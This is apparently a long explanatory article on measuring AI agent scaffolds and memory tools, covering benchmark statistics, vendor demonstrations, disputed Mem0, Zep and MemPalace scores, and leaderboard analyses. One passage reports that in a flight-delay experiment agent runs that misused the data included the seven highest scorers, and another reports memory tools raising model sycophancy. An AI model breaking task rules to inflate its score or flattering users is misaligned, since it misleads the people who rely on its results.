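At 70% on 500 tasks, this gives 2.05 points. An estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time, so the range is about 66% to 74%. For the difference between two scores A and B, an unpaired comparison combines the two errors:

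SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Two scores of 70% have a combined standard error of 2.9 points, so the scores could differ by up to about 5.7 points by chance. If both runs used the same tasks, a paired comparison usually gives a narrower range. Let d_i be 1 if only the new set-up passes task i, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. Then

paired SE = √(Var(d)/n)

When the two set-ups are equally good, Var(d) equals the flip rate. With a flip rate of 8%, they disagree on 40 of the 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.26 points, and the 95% range shrinks to 2.5 points either way.

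However, if the true gain were 2.5 points, the measured gain would fall below that threshold and go undetected about half the time. For 80% statistical power, the true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.5 points.

The 8% is an important assumption. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p). At a 70% pass rate, the two models would disagree on about 21% of tasks. Two versions of one scaffold may agree more often than two different models do, but a tester should measure how often they disagree.

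| Comparison on 500 tasks at about 70% | Standard error | 95% range by chance | True gain needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.9 points | ±5.7 points | 8.1 points |
| Paired, 21% of tasks flip | 2.0 points | ±4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Paired, 8% of tasks flip | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points | 3.5 points |

On a small benchmark, even a paired comparison may have little chance of detecting a real difference. The usual exact test ignores the tasks on which two runs agree and treats the others as coin flips. Five flips would all land the same way by chance about 6% of the time, so significance requires at least six tasks on which the runs disagree. Liu and Han calculated that when two runs disagree on 14% of tasks, a comparison on fewer than 55 tasks cannot reach 80% power, whatever the size of the difference.

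### Uncertainty about the run and about the tasks

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from the run, since the agent might have done better or worse on another attempt at the same tasks. The other comes from the tasks, since the benchmark's creators might have picked easier or harder ones. With K attempts at each task,

variance of the score = (task variance + run variance/K)/n

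Attempting each task more times reduces only the part of the variance that comes from randomness between runs. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, two attempts per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of attempts could cut it by more than two-thirds.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, at their median noise level, detecting a gain of 2 points with 80% power takes about 9 runs of each set-up. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36, and a gain of 5 points takes 2. These figures account only for variation between runs, so nine runs of each set-up could establish that a new scaffold is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better at fixing bugs in other projects.

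In an example from Wang, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions. Each model gives the same answers every time, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would always produce the same 2-point gap, but the gap could easily reverse on another 100 questions. The second model is better if only the original 100 questions matter, but most people who read a benchmark score want to know about other tasks too.

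In paired comparisons, random variation between runs usually adds more error than the choice of tasks, so reruns are worthwhile. Wang compared two training checkpoints of a model on SWE-bench Verified and found that the standard error from the tasks was only about a sixth of that from the run. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance, to 3.5. When scaffolds work in very different ways, the difference between their scores may vary more from task to task, so this ratio may not hold.

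A tester can also get a better estimate of the standard deviation from a few reruns by measuring the variation on each task and then averaging it across tasks. Three or five total scores give a poor estimate. When Wang simulated 100 questions with five attempts at each, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate.

All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but benchmarks often contain clusters of related ones. SWE-bench Verified has many tasks from the same projects, so an add-on that helps an agent find its way around Django could gain on dozens of them at once. Miller's adjustment adds a term for related tasks:

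clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

where s_i is the score on task i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks in the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to rise and fall together, the standard error grows. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the adjusted figure was three times the unadjusted one. On a test that repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was nearly double. A paired comparison needs the same adjustment, applied to the differences d_i.

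### Picking the best of many variants

Suppose a developer writes ten versions of a prompt, none of which changes the model's performance, and runs each once. If the noise in each score is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the ten will score about 2.3 points above the original on average, because the highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 versions would score almost 3.8 points above the original.

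Some versions may really help, but the winner's score will still flatter it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when the developer measures the versions on a fresh set of tasks:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is 1.54 for ten versions. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, σ is 1.8 points and h² is 0.31. The winner will look about 2.8 points better than the average version but is really about 0.9 points better.

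Trying one change at a time does not avoid the problem if the developer keeps only changes that seem to help. At this noise level, a change that lowers the true score by 1.5 points will look like an improvement 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of 0.8 points in those cases. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 11 open-weight models and found that reporting the score used to choose the winning tuned version consistently overstated performance.

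Choosing runs by their scores can also favour those that broke the rules. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs in the intensive comparison misused the data, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore recommend checking every attempt for violations before ranking any.

Statisticians correct for multiple comparisons by requiring stronger evidence from each test when there are more tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten variants, each needs a p-value of 0.5% or less. Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with a tenth of 5%, the next smallest with a ninth, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

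Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared how much three scaffolds gained from a larger model, using Holm's method to correct for making three comparisons. The scaffold PI gained more than either of the others, and both differences remained statistically significant after the correction. But they had noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, which a correction for three comparisons can't account for. When they tested the same programs on flights from a later year, PI's extra gain over OpenCode, one of the other two scaffolds, shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer distinguishable from noise.

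A correction also doesn't lower the winner's inflated score. To measure the gain, the developer has to run the winner and the original again and report only the new result. In the example of the ten useless prompts, the gain in that new run would average zero. *Contain, Conform, Compare* follows this pattern, with a screening stage on 48 tasks and a confirmation stage on 128, and runs the baseline alongside the candidates in both stages.

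A fresh run on the tasks the developer used to choose the winner removes the luck of the original run but keeps any advantage specific to those tasks. A fresh run on held-out tasks removes both. In the flight-delay experiment, the agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006. The programs that obeyed the rules beat the starting version by an average of 0.028 on other flights from that year, but by 0.009 on flights from 2007.

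## Demonstrations and vendors' own tests, with memory tools as the main case

Developers often launch a scaffold or an add-on with a demonstration, such as a video of an agent building an app, and they choose which run to show. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time and its developers try ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. People who see only a successful run can't tell this agent from one that succeeds every time.

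Researchers write the chance of success in at least one of k attempts as pass@k, and the chance of success in all k as pass^k. They can estimate both from n recorded attempts at a task, c of which succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that passed 4 of 10 attempts has a pass@3 of 83% and a pass^3 of 3%. Pass@3 may be enough for a programmer whose tests can pick out a working patch among three, but a company whose agent issues refunds unsupervised needs to know pass^3.

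Developers also choose which task to demonstrate. Suppose an agent always solves a fifth of tasks and always fails the rest. Rerunning a failed task won't help, but a developer who tries ten tasks picked at random has an 89% chance of getting at least one success to show.

Viewers therefore need to know how many attempts there were. At the usual 5% threshold, ten successes in ten attempts rule out success rates below about 74%, while one success in one attempt rules out only rates below 5%. If viewers see one success and don't know how many attempts were made, they can rule out almost no success rates.

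### Demonstrations that outsiders checked

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. One launch video showed Devin completing a job from the freelancing site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, repeated the job and found that Devin had not done what the client asked for and that some of the bugs Devin fixed were in code it had written itself.

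In *Thoughts on a Month with Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) gave Devin 20 tasks. It succeeded on 3 and failed on 14, and the other 3 results were unclear. They could not predict which tasks would work. Cognition's launch material had included a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, which gave buyers a much better idea of what to expect than the videos did. Devin has changed a great deal since then.

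A demonstration from January 2026 held up better. Cursor, which makes a code editor, announced that a group of agents had written a web browser of more than a million lines of code in about a week. Cursor published the code, and people who tried to compile it initially got errors. After some repairs, Simon Willison built the browser and opened real web pages in it, with visible glitches. This supports the claim that agents can produce a roughly working browser, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed or whether a simpler scaffold would have done as well.

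One success is enough to show that something is possible, if others can check the result. For example, a valid counterexample disproves a mathematical conjecture no matter how many earlier attempts failed. Checkers also need to know what help the agent had, since a person may have stepped in or the answer may have been online. Showing improvement takes more evidence, because the old set-up might also have succeeded if given ten tries. Testimonials aren't enough either, because users can be wrong even about whether a tool made them faster.

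### What memory tools do and how vendors test them

Vendors of memory tools usually publish benchmark scores as well as demonstrations. Many use the same two benchmarks, and they check one another's work, so their claims are unusually easy to examine.

If a user mentions being vegetarian in March, an assistant with a memory tool should not suggest chicken in May. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe how their company's tool does this:

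1. After each exchange, a model reads the new messages, a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before them. It writes down any facts worth keeping.
2. For each new fact, the software finds the ten most similar facts already in the store. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The model adds the new fact, merges it with an old one, deletes an old fact that it contradicts, or does nothing.
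4. When the user asks a question, the software finds the stored facts most similar to it and puts them in the prompt.

A second version of Mem0 also stores the facts as a graph, in which people, places and things are points and their relationships are links. Zep, a rival product, uses a graph too. Other tools keep the original conversation and search it.

LoCoMo, the older benchmark, has ten long conversations between pairs of fictional people and almost 2,000 questions about them. Most testers use 1,540 of the questions, leaving out a category about things the conversations never mention. A model grades each answer against an answer key. Reported averages for the length of a conversation range from 16,000 to 26,000 tokens, so a current model can easily read a whole one at once.

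LongMemEval has 500 questions about chat histories of roughly 115,000 tokens, spread over about 40 sessions. It tests whether an assistant can combine facts from several sessions, reason about dates, notice when the user has updated a fact, and admit that something never came up.

### Mem0, Zep and Letta

Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on LoCoMo with the small model GPT-4o mini. Their headline result was that Mem0 scored 66.9%, a 26% relative improvement over the 52.9% scored by the memory feature in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The graph version of Mem0 scored 68.4%. But the same model scored 72.9% when it was given the whole conversation instead, so by this measure both versions of Mem0 lowered accuracy.

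Mem0 was much cheaper and faster than putting the whole conversation in the prompt. It used 1,764 tokens of memories instead of 26,031 tokens of conversation, and 95% of its answers arrived within 1.4 seconds, compared with 17.1 seconds for the whole conversation. Chhikara and colleagues reported these figures openly and argued that the trade-off was worthwhile. Their results support a claim about value for money, but a reader who saw only "26%" might have expected the model to give more correct answers with Mem0 than without it.

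They also gave each score a margin of about ±0.15 points, based on ten runs. That margin doesn't account for the choice of questions, which would add a standard error of about 1.2 points even if all 1,540 questions were independent. The questions come from just ten conversations, so the error is probably larger. The base version's 0.9-point lead over Zep is therefore weak evidence that it is the better tool.

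In *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep objected to the whole comparison, saying Mem0's testers had set up its product wrongly. It said they had given both speakers the role of "user", so Zep treated them as one person whose identity kept changing. They had also put dates in the message text instead of the date field, and run searches one after another, which made Zep look slower. With these faults fixed, Zep reported a score of 75.1%.

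Zep had first announced 84% and then corrected its calculation. Mem0's chief technology officer replied that the true figure was 58.44%, arguing that Zep had wrongly counted a category that testers normally leave out. Although each company knew its own product well, their published figures for Zep differed by more than 16 points even after Zep's correction.

Letta, which makes a scaffold for agents with memory, describes a simpler approach in *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025). Its researchers put each LoCoMo conversation in a file and let an agent, also using GPT-4o mini, search it. The agent scored 74.0%. It could rephrase its query and search again until it found what it needed, and Letta concluded that an agent's skill at searching matters more than the kind of store it searches.

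Letta's software also computed embeddings for the files, so this did not test plain text search alone. Letta also did not match the amount of computation, and an agent that searches five times may beat a tool that searches once, even if the tool has the better store. Still, vendors of specialised memory tools should have to show that their tools beat this set-up.

Memori Labs, another vendor, later ran its own comparison and put its own product first.

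| Tester | Mem0 | Zep | Tester's own product, if another | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues, for Mem0 | 68.4% | 66.0% | | 72.9% |
| Zep | 68.4% (Mem0's figure) | 75.1% | | 72.9% (Mem0's figure) |
| Letta | 68.5% (Mem0's figure) | | 74.0% | |
| Memori Labs | 62.5% | 79.1% | 82.0% | 87.5% |

Each vendor's product ranked first among the memory tools in its own test. Two of the tests also included a fresh run of a simple baseline, in which the model was given the whole conversation, and this baseline beat every memory tool in both.

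The scores have since risen but still differ. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) gives 92.5% for Mem0 and lists Zep's claim of 94.7%. It attributes most of the disagreement between vendors to which model answers the questions, which model judges the answers, and whether another model reorders the search results first.

### A faulty answer key and a lenient judge

Some of the disputed points may depend on errors in LoCoMo itself. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) reports 99 wrong entries in the answer key, or 6.4% of the 1,540 questions. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. Another gives the wrong date for "last Saturday", and 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

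A system that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 93.6% with a strict judge. Zep claims 94.7% and a vendor called ZeroMemory claims 96.1%, both above that score. The actual judge is not strict, so these claims don't prove cheating.

The auditors wrote a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to every question and had GPT-4o mini grade the answers with the usual instructions. It accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the answers that were merely vague. Weak memory tools tend to produce vague answers like these because they find the right conversation but miss the detail.

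penfieldlabs concluded that differences smaller than 63 points can't be interpreted, but that goes too far. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer and 62.81% of wrong ones. A system that is really right 27% of the time would then score about 73%, and a true gap of 10 points between two systems would shrink to 3.7. Real systems also make specific errors, which the judge usually catches, so the distortion should be smaller. The leniency makes good and bad tools look more alike than they are, but it doesn't make their scores meaningless.

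The auditors work on a competing memory product, so they had a reason to look for faults, but they published all 99 errors, and anyone can check them against the conversations. Vendors sometimes find such faults in their own tests. AutoMem withdrew what it called a "fake 100%" on one LoCoMo category after correcting its grader.

### MemPalace's perfect scores

On 6 April 2026 the developer Ben Sigman announced MemPalace, a free memory tool he had made with the actress Milla Jovovich. His post claimed a score of 100% on LoCoMo and the first perfect score on LongMemEval. Penfield reported in *Milla Jovovich just released an AI memory system* that the post had over 1.5 million views within a day. The project's files already contained most of what a reader needed to recognize that the scores were misleading.

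LongMemEval tests whether a system can answer questions, but MemPalace's test only retrieved past sessions and never produced an answer. For each question, the software returned the five sessions that seemed most relevant, and the test counted a success if at least one was on the benchmark's list of sessions containing the evidence. This measure, called retrieval recall, is easier than answering. Finding one session earned full credit even when a question needed facts from several.

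After a first round of corrections, the project's front page (MemPalace, 2026) still ranked its 100% recall score above the 94.87% of a rival, Mastra, although Mastra's figure was the share of questions it had answered correctly. The project later acknowledged in its correction log, *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026), that a system could have 100% recall and still answer only 40% of questions correctly, and that the scores of about 85% listed for Mem0 and Zep had no published source.

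The mistake is easy to repeat. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory*, examined MemPalace's code and put its question-answering accuracy at about 67%. They described the confusion between recall and question-answering accuracy, but then included Mastra's 94.9%, a question-answering score, in a table of recall scores.

The perfect score on LongMemEval is unreliable even as a measure of recall, because the developers reached it by working on the test questions themselves. An earlier version had scored 99.4%, failing three of the 500 questions. The project's benchmark notes, published under its other name, MemPal (2026), list a separate fix for each failure. The developers gave extra weight to phrases in quotation marks because one question contained such a phrase, and to personal names because another was about someone called Rachel. For the third, about a school reunion,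 they added patterns such as "I still remember". They then ran the same 500 questions again. In the notes, they described this as "teaching to the test".

The developers later set aside 450 questions and reported that the tool scored 98.4% on them without help from a language model. That figure is more believable, but it may still be slightly too high, because they made the split after writing the fixes and had used failures from the full set to guide earlier versions.

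The software got a perfect LoCoMo score because it returned the whole conversation every time. It retrieved up to 50 sessions for each question, and no LoCoMo conversation has more than 32. The language model Claude Sonnet then picked out the relevant session. With a limit of ten sessions and no language model, basic search found the evidence 60.3% of the time. Ten sessions are more than a third of an average LoCoMo conversation, so choosing ten at random would include any particular session about 37% of the time.

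The post also promised a tool that needed no paid model, although both perfect scores came from versions that called one.

Other launch claims had similar problems. The developers had advertised "30x lossless compression", but their compressed format lowered recall on LongMemEval from 96.6% to 84.2%. In their own example, it increased the token count from 66 to 73. They also credited the "palace", a system of labels called wings and rooms, with a 34-point gain in recall. That gain came from searching only within the right wing and room, which is an ordinary database filter. Dey and Viradecha report that the version that used rooms scored 89.4% on LongMemEval, below the 96.6% for searching everything.

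Jovovich and Sigman admitted several of these faults within a day and thanked their critics. On 14 April the MemPalace project removed the 100% claims and the comparisons with rivals. It also deleted the 34-point claim, which had stayed on several pages for a week after the retraction. The 96.6% figure on the front page is now labelled as retrieval recall, and the project explains why it no longer ranks MemPalace against other tools.

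Outsiders did reproduce the 96.6% result when they reran the test. The result comes from storing conversations word for word and searching them with a standard free embedding model, which gives developers of more elaborate tools a simple, useful baseline to beat.

### A comparison by outsiders

*Beyond the Context Window* (2026), by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit of Bricks Technology, compares Mem0's open-source software with the simplest alternative, which is to send the model the entire history. GPT-5 mini answered the questions in both set-ups.

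| Benchmark | Mem0 | Entire history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 57.7% | 92.9% | 35.2 points |
| LongMemEval | 49.0% | 82.4% | 33.4 points |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5% | 69.8% | 7.3 points |

The gap on LoCoMo was 6 points or less in Mem0's own paper. Part of the change may come from the newer model, which can make better use of long text. The set-ups differed in other ways, including the judge and the model that extracted the facts.

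Mem0 lost information when it reduced each LongMemEval history from about 101,600 tokens to 2,909. When one user said they went to yoga twice a week and later said three times, Mem0 kept the older figure. It also answered that zero days had passed between two museum visits, because it had stored an interest in art-themed day trips but not the dates. It did best on PersonaMem, which asks about lasting preferences and habits, the kind of fact that a summary keeps.

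Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested one product in one configuration, with a very small model extracting the facts, so their results don't establish how memory tools perform in general. Mem0 released a new algorithm in April 2026 and reports that its LongMemEval score rose from 67.8% to 94.4%. It did not publish a matching run with the entire history, so the reported scores don't show whether the tool now performs as well as giving the model the entire history.

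The new version also retrieves more text. According to Mem0's *Memory Evaluation*, it retrieves up to 200 memories per question, and the retrieved text averages just under 7,000 tokens. That is more than a quarter of the conversation on LoCoMo but only about 6% of the history on LongMemEval, so the high LongMemEval score is more impressive.

### The case for memory tools

Cost is the best argument for a memory tool in this study. Let W be the one-time cost of extracting the facts and r the cost of each question after that. Without the tool, the first question costs F and each later one costs c, because providers give a discount on text that they have processed recently. After N questions,

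cost with memory = W + N × r

cost with the entire history = F + (N − 1) × c

For a history of about 100,000 tokens, building the memory cost 4.4 cents, and each question then cost 0.13 cents. Sending the full history instead cost 2.65 cents for the first question and 0.36 cents for each later one. Memory became cheaper overall at the tenth question, and after 20 questions it had cost 7.0 cents, compared with 9.5 cents for sending the full history.

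Wrong answers also raise the cost of each correct one. At the accuracies measured on LongMemEval, 20 questions would yield about 10 correct answers with Mem0 and 16 without it, so each correct answer would cost 0.71 cents with Mem0 and 0.57 cents without. On these figures, Mem0 would become cheaper per correct answer only at about the 37th question.

The discount makes a large difference, but it may not apply when people return to an assistant days later, because providers keep processed text for a limited time. If every question were charged at full price, Mem0 would be cheaper from the second question, and cheaper per correct answer from the third or fourth. Mem0's speed is also an advantage, since few customers will wait 17 seconds for a reply.

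A memory tool can also raise accuracy when the model handles long texts poorly. Mastra reported that GPT-4o, an older model, scored 84.2% on LongMemEval with its tool and 60.2% when given the entire history instead. The histories nearly filled GPT-4o's context window. As penfieldlabs points out, many current models have far larger context windows, so such an advantage may disappear on the same benchmark with a newer model.

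Some conversation histories won't fit in any context window. The benchmark BEAM has conversations of up to 10 million tokens. Mem0 reports scoring 64.1% on the 1-million-token version and 48.6% on the 10-million-token version. BEAM's creators also built a memory system, which beat their strongest baselines without one by 3.5% to 12.7%. With histories this long, a developer has to select from the history or compress it, so the useful comparison is between different memory tools, or between a memory tool and plain search.

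### When remembering makes answers worse

LoCoMo and LongMemEval mostly test whether a system can recall a fact when asked about it. In daily use, a memory tool may also bring up old facts unrelated to the question. *MemTrapBench* (2026) tests for the harm this can cause and finds that existing memory systems still struggle. *Memadapter* (2026) describes the benchmark as 1,050 cases in which a remembered detail either locks the model into an unsuitable line of reasoning or distorts its beliefs.

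A different benchmark with the same name, from *The Compliance Trap* (2026), gives web-browsing agents helpful, conflicting or irrelevant memories of similar length, with the irrelevant ones as an active control. Agents adopted the conflicting advice 25 to 41 points more often than the helpful advice. This gap exaggerates the problem, because the helpful memories often recommended what the agent would have done anyway. Still, the results show that agents will act on bad memories, which a test of recall would miss.

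Vendors also dispute these findings. The AI company Writer reported that memory systems made models up to 25 times as sycophantic. Zep's *Sycophancy is a design choice* replies that the 25-fold increase occurred with Mem0, and that Writer had prompted the model to answer "solely" from its memories. It adds that Mem0 discards the assistant's side of the conversation by default, while Zep keeps it. The objection to the prompt is fair, but Zep benefits if Mem0 is blamed.

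### What sponsored drug trials suggest

Drugs also tend to do well in trials that their makers pay for. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies that compared company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

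Standard checks for bias, such as whether the researchers had randomised patients properly, did not explain the difference. A sponsor can run careful trials and still tilt the evidence, for instance by giving the rival drug at a poor dose or publishing only the trials that went well. Companies might also mainly sponsor trials of products they have good reason to expect will work, so bias may not explain all of the difference.

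Mem0's test of Zep resembles the trial in which the rival drug was poorly dosed. Mem0's testers knew their own product well and had far less reason to spend days tuning a competitor's, which could have lowered Zep's score without any intent to hurt it. Zep's engineers had the opposite incentive, and they got a higher score for Zep.

Before the test, a vendor could reduce this bias with little effort by fixing the scoring rules and sending each rival the proposed configuration for its product. Zep, for example, could then have pointed out the misused date field.

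## What leaderboards and audits of published papers can show

A leaderboard ranks agents by their scores on a benchmark. The entries usually come from many teams, so one company's interests affect a leaderboard less than they affect a vendor's own test. But the scores are observational data, like the records of patients who chose their own treatment. Each team picks a scaffold, tunes it for as long as its resources allow and reports the best result. If one team spends three months fitting a scaffold to its model and another enters a rival model in a scaffold it downloaded and did not tune, nobody can tell from the ranking which model is better.

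A model's score can differ greatly between scaffolds. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the open-source scaffold SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% in a scaffold from the model's developer, xAI, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues collected. Vats and Golev (2026) note in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that public leaderboards typically list a model's name and pass rate but often include too little information about its scaffold.

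Published papers have similar gaps. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier results for 12 model set-ups on nine benchmarks. They found that four or more of the set-ups had been run in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. In their review of coding experiments, described earlier, Baltes and Treude rarely found exact scaffold versions. Liu and Han report that the earlier scaffold comparisons they reviewed ran each combination of model and scaffold only once or twice. Audits like these can identify missing details but can't show whether those details would have changed the results.

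### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to remove some of these differences. They ran the agents themselves on common infrastructure, which graded every attempt the same way and recorded its cost and every model call. Their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents, but the comparisons between scaffolds are still useful.

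For most benchmarks, the team used a specialist scaffold that other researchers had built for that kind of task. On two benchmarks, they also compared it with their own generalist scaffold, which kept the same tools and prompts throughout. The specialist scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. If each scaffold had an even chance of winning each comparison, the specialist would do at least this well about 7% of the time on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.3% of the time on SWE-bench Verified Mini. These percentages are rough because all 12 comparisons on a benchmark share the same tasks and the same two scaffolds. The generalist cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

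On Online Mind2Web, a test of website navigation, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, about nine times the $171 for GPT-5 in SeeAct, though their scores were only 2 points apart. The two runs used different models as well as different scaffolds, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold.

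Even with common infrastructure, some combinations of model and scaffold can still go untested. A later version of the data covered 13 models and two scaffolds on the programming benchmark USACO, but only one model had been run with both scaffolds.

### Two analyses of the same data

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL's results for 18 models to test whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in accuracy. Their initial regression predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the cost of the run, and explained about 52% of the variance. Adding the scaffold improved the regression more than adding the model did.

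This doesn't establish that scaffolds matter more. Most of the specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each one to its own benchmark. Each model, however, gets a single estimate for all the benchmarks, which can't reflect that it is, for example, good at browsing but poor at science. Also, where stronger models cost more to run, controlling for cost removes part of the model's contribution.

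Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed HAL data with a different statistical model. They estimated a probability of about 50% that models vary more than scaffolds in overall performance, and 84% that scaffolds differ more than models in which tasks they help to solve. A new scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without changing the total number.

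Both analyses found that a model's rank can depend heavily on the scaffold. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed, compared with 50% if the order were random. They also claim that a specialist scaffold can sometimes reach the same accuracy at a hundredth of the cost. They warn that the specialists may be overfitted to their benchmarks, and that all these gains are relative to HAL's generalist scaffold. A weaker baseline would have made every specialist look better.

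Hardy and colleagues also calculated how reliable HAL's rankings are, on a scale where 1 means that the order reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of complete agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the nine benchmarks. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Testing more tasks would barely help, because as the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

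V_model / (V_model + V_fit/n)

Here V_model is the variance between models, V_fit is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153, so testers need more scaffolds to rank models there.

### The 34-point gap

Zhang and colleagues cite HAL results with large gaps between scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

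Sonnet's two scores correspond to 34 and 17 solved tasks out of 50. If the scores are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 9 points and a 95% range of roughly 16 to 52 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but 34 points is an imprecise estimate of its size. Gaps chosen because they are large also tend to overstate the typical effect.

Much of the gap probably comes from comparing a specialized scaffold with a general one. SWE-agent gives the model an interface designed for editing code. The generalist scaffold requires the model to write Python for every action, and uses the same set-up for fixing bugs as for handling airline bookings. GPT-5 solved only six of the 50 tasks with the generalist scaffold, which suggests that the two worked badly together.

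The result is good evidence that programmers should prefer SWE-agent to this generalist scaffold. But it is little help in choosing among products that were all built for programming, which is the choice most programmers face. When Liu and Han compared three such products, most of the gaps on their larger task set were under 5 points.

### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues use these gaps to support what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in scaffold H, and define

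HV(M) = variance of B(M, H) across scaffolds, for one model

MV(H) = variance of B(M, H) across models, for one scaffold

The thesis is that HV is often at least as large as MV when the tasks are long and the models are of similar strength. The argument is that a model receives only the context the scaffold builds, and can recover from a failed command only if the scaffold reports the failure. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't use information the scaffold doesn't give it.

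One objection is that better models will soon manage their own context and recovery. Zhang and colleagues reply that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing them as its models improved. That shows developers still find scaffolds useful, but not that the choice between good scaffolds matters more than the choice of model.

They also tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, averaging each score over two runs.

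| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average HV was 7.8 times the average MV. In a standard decomposition of these nine scores, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variance, the model for 3%, and the interaction between them for 9%. The interaction reflects that some models gained more than others from the same scaffold change.

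The study's design made a high ratio likely. Zhang and colleagues picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (44.6 to 45.4) but scaffolds that differed widely. The minimal scaffold did not retry failed tool calls, while the full one checked every step and could return to an earlier state. They acknowledge that the ratio is not universal.

The reruns were also unusually consistent. The two runs of each combination differed by at most one task in 100, whereas two runs on 100 tasks would typically differ by almost 4 points at the noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how much the scores would vary in another laboratory.

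### Why the answer depends on what was compared

If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in all three scaffolds, every scaffold effect would be the same, and moving from the minimal scaffold to the full one would still add 10 points on average. But the scaffold's share of the variance would fall from 88% to 14%, and the model's share would rise from 3% to 85%. A variance share depends on which models and scaffolds are compared, so including one weak model can reverse the conclusion about which factor matters more.

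The choice of scaffolds affects the result in the same way. *ShellBench* (2026) ran 11 models in five scaffolds and measured how far each scaffold moved scores from a model's average. The standard deviation was 1.4 points for OpenClaw and 4.7 for Claude Code, so leaving out Claude Code would make scaffolds look less important.

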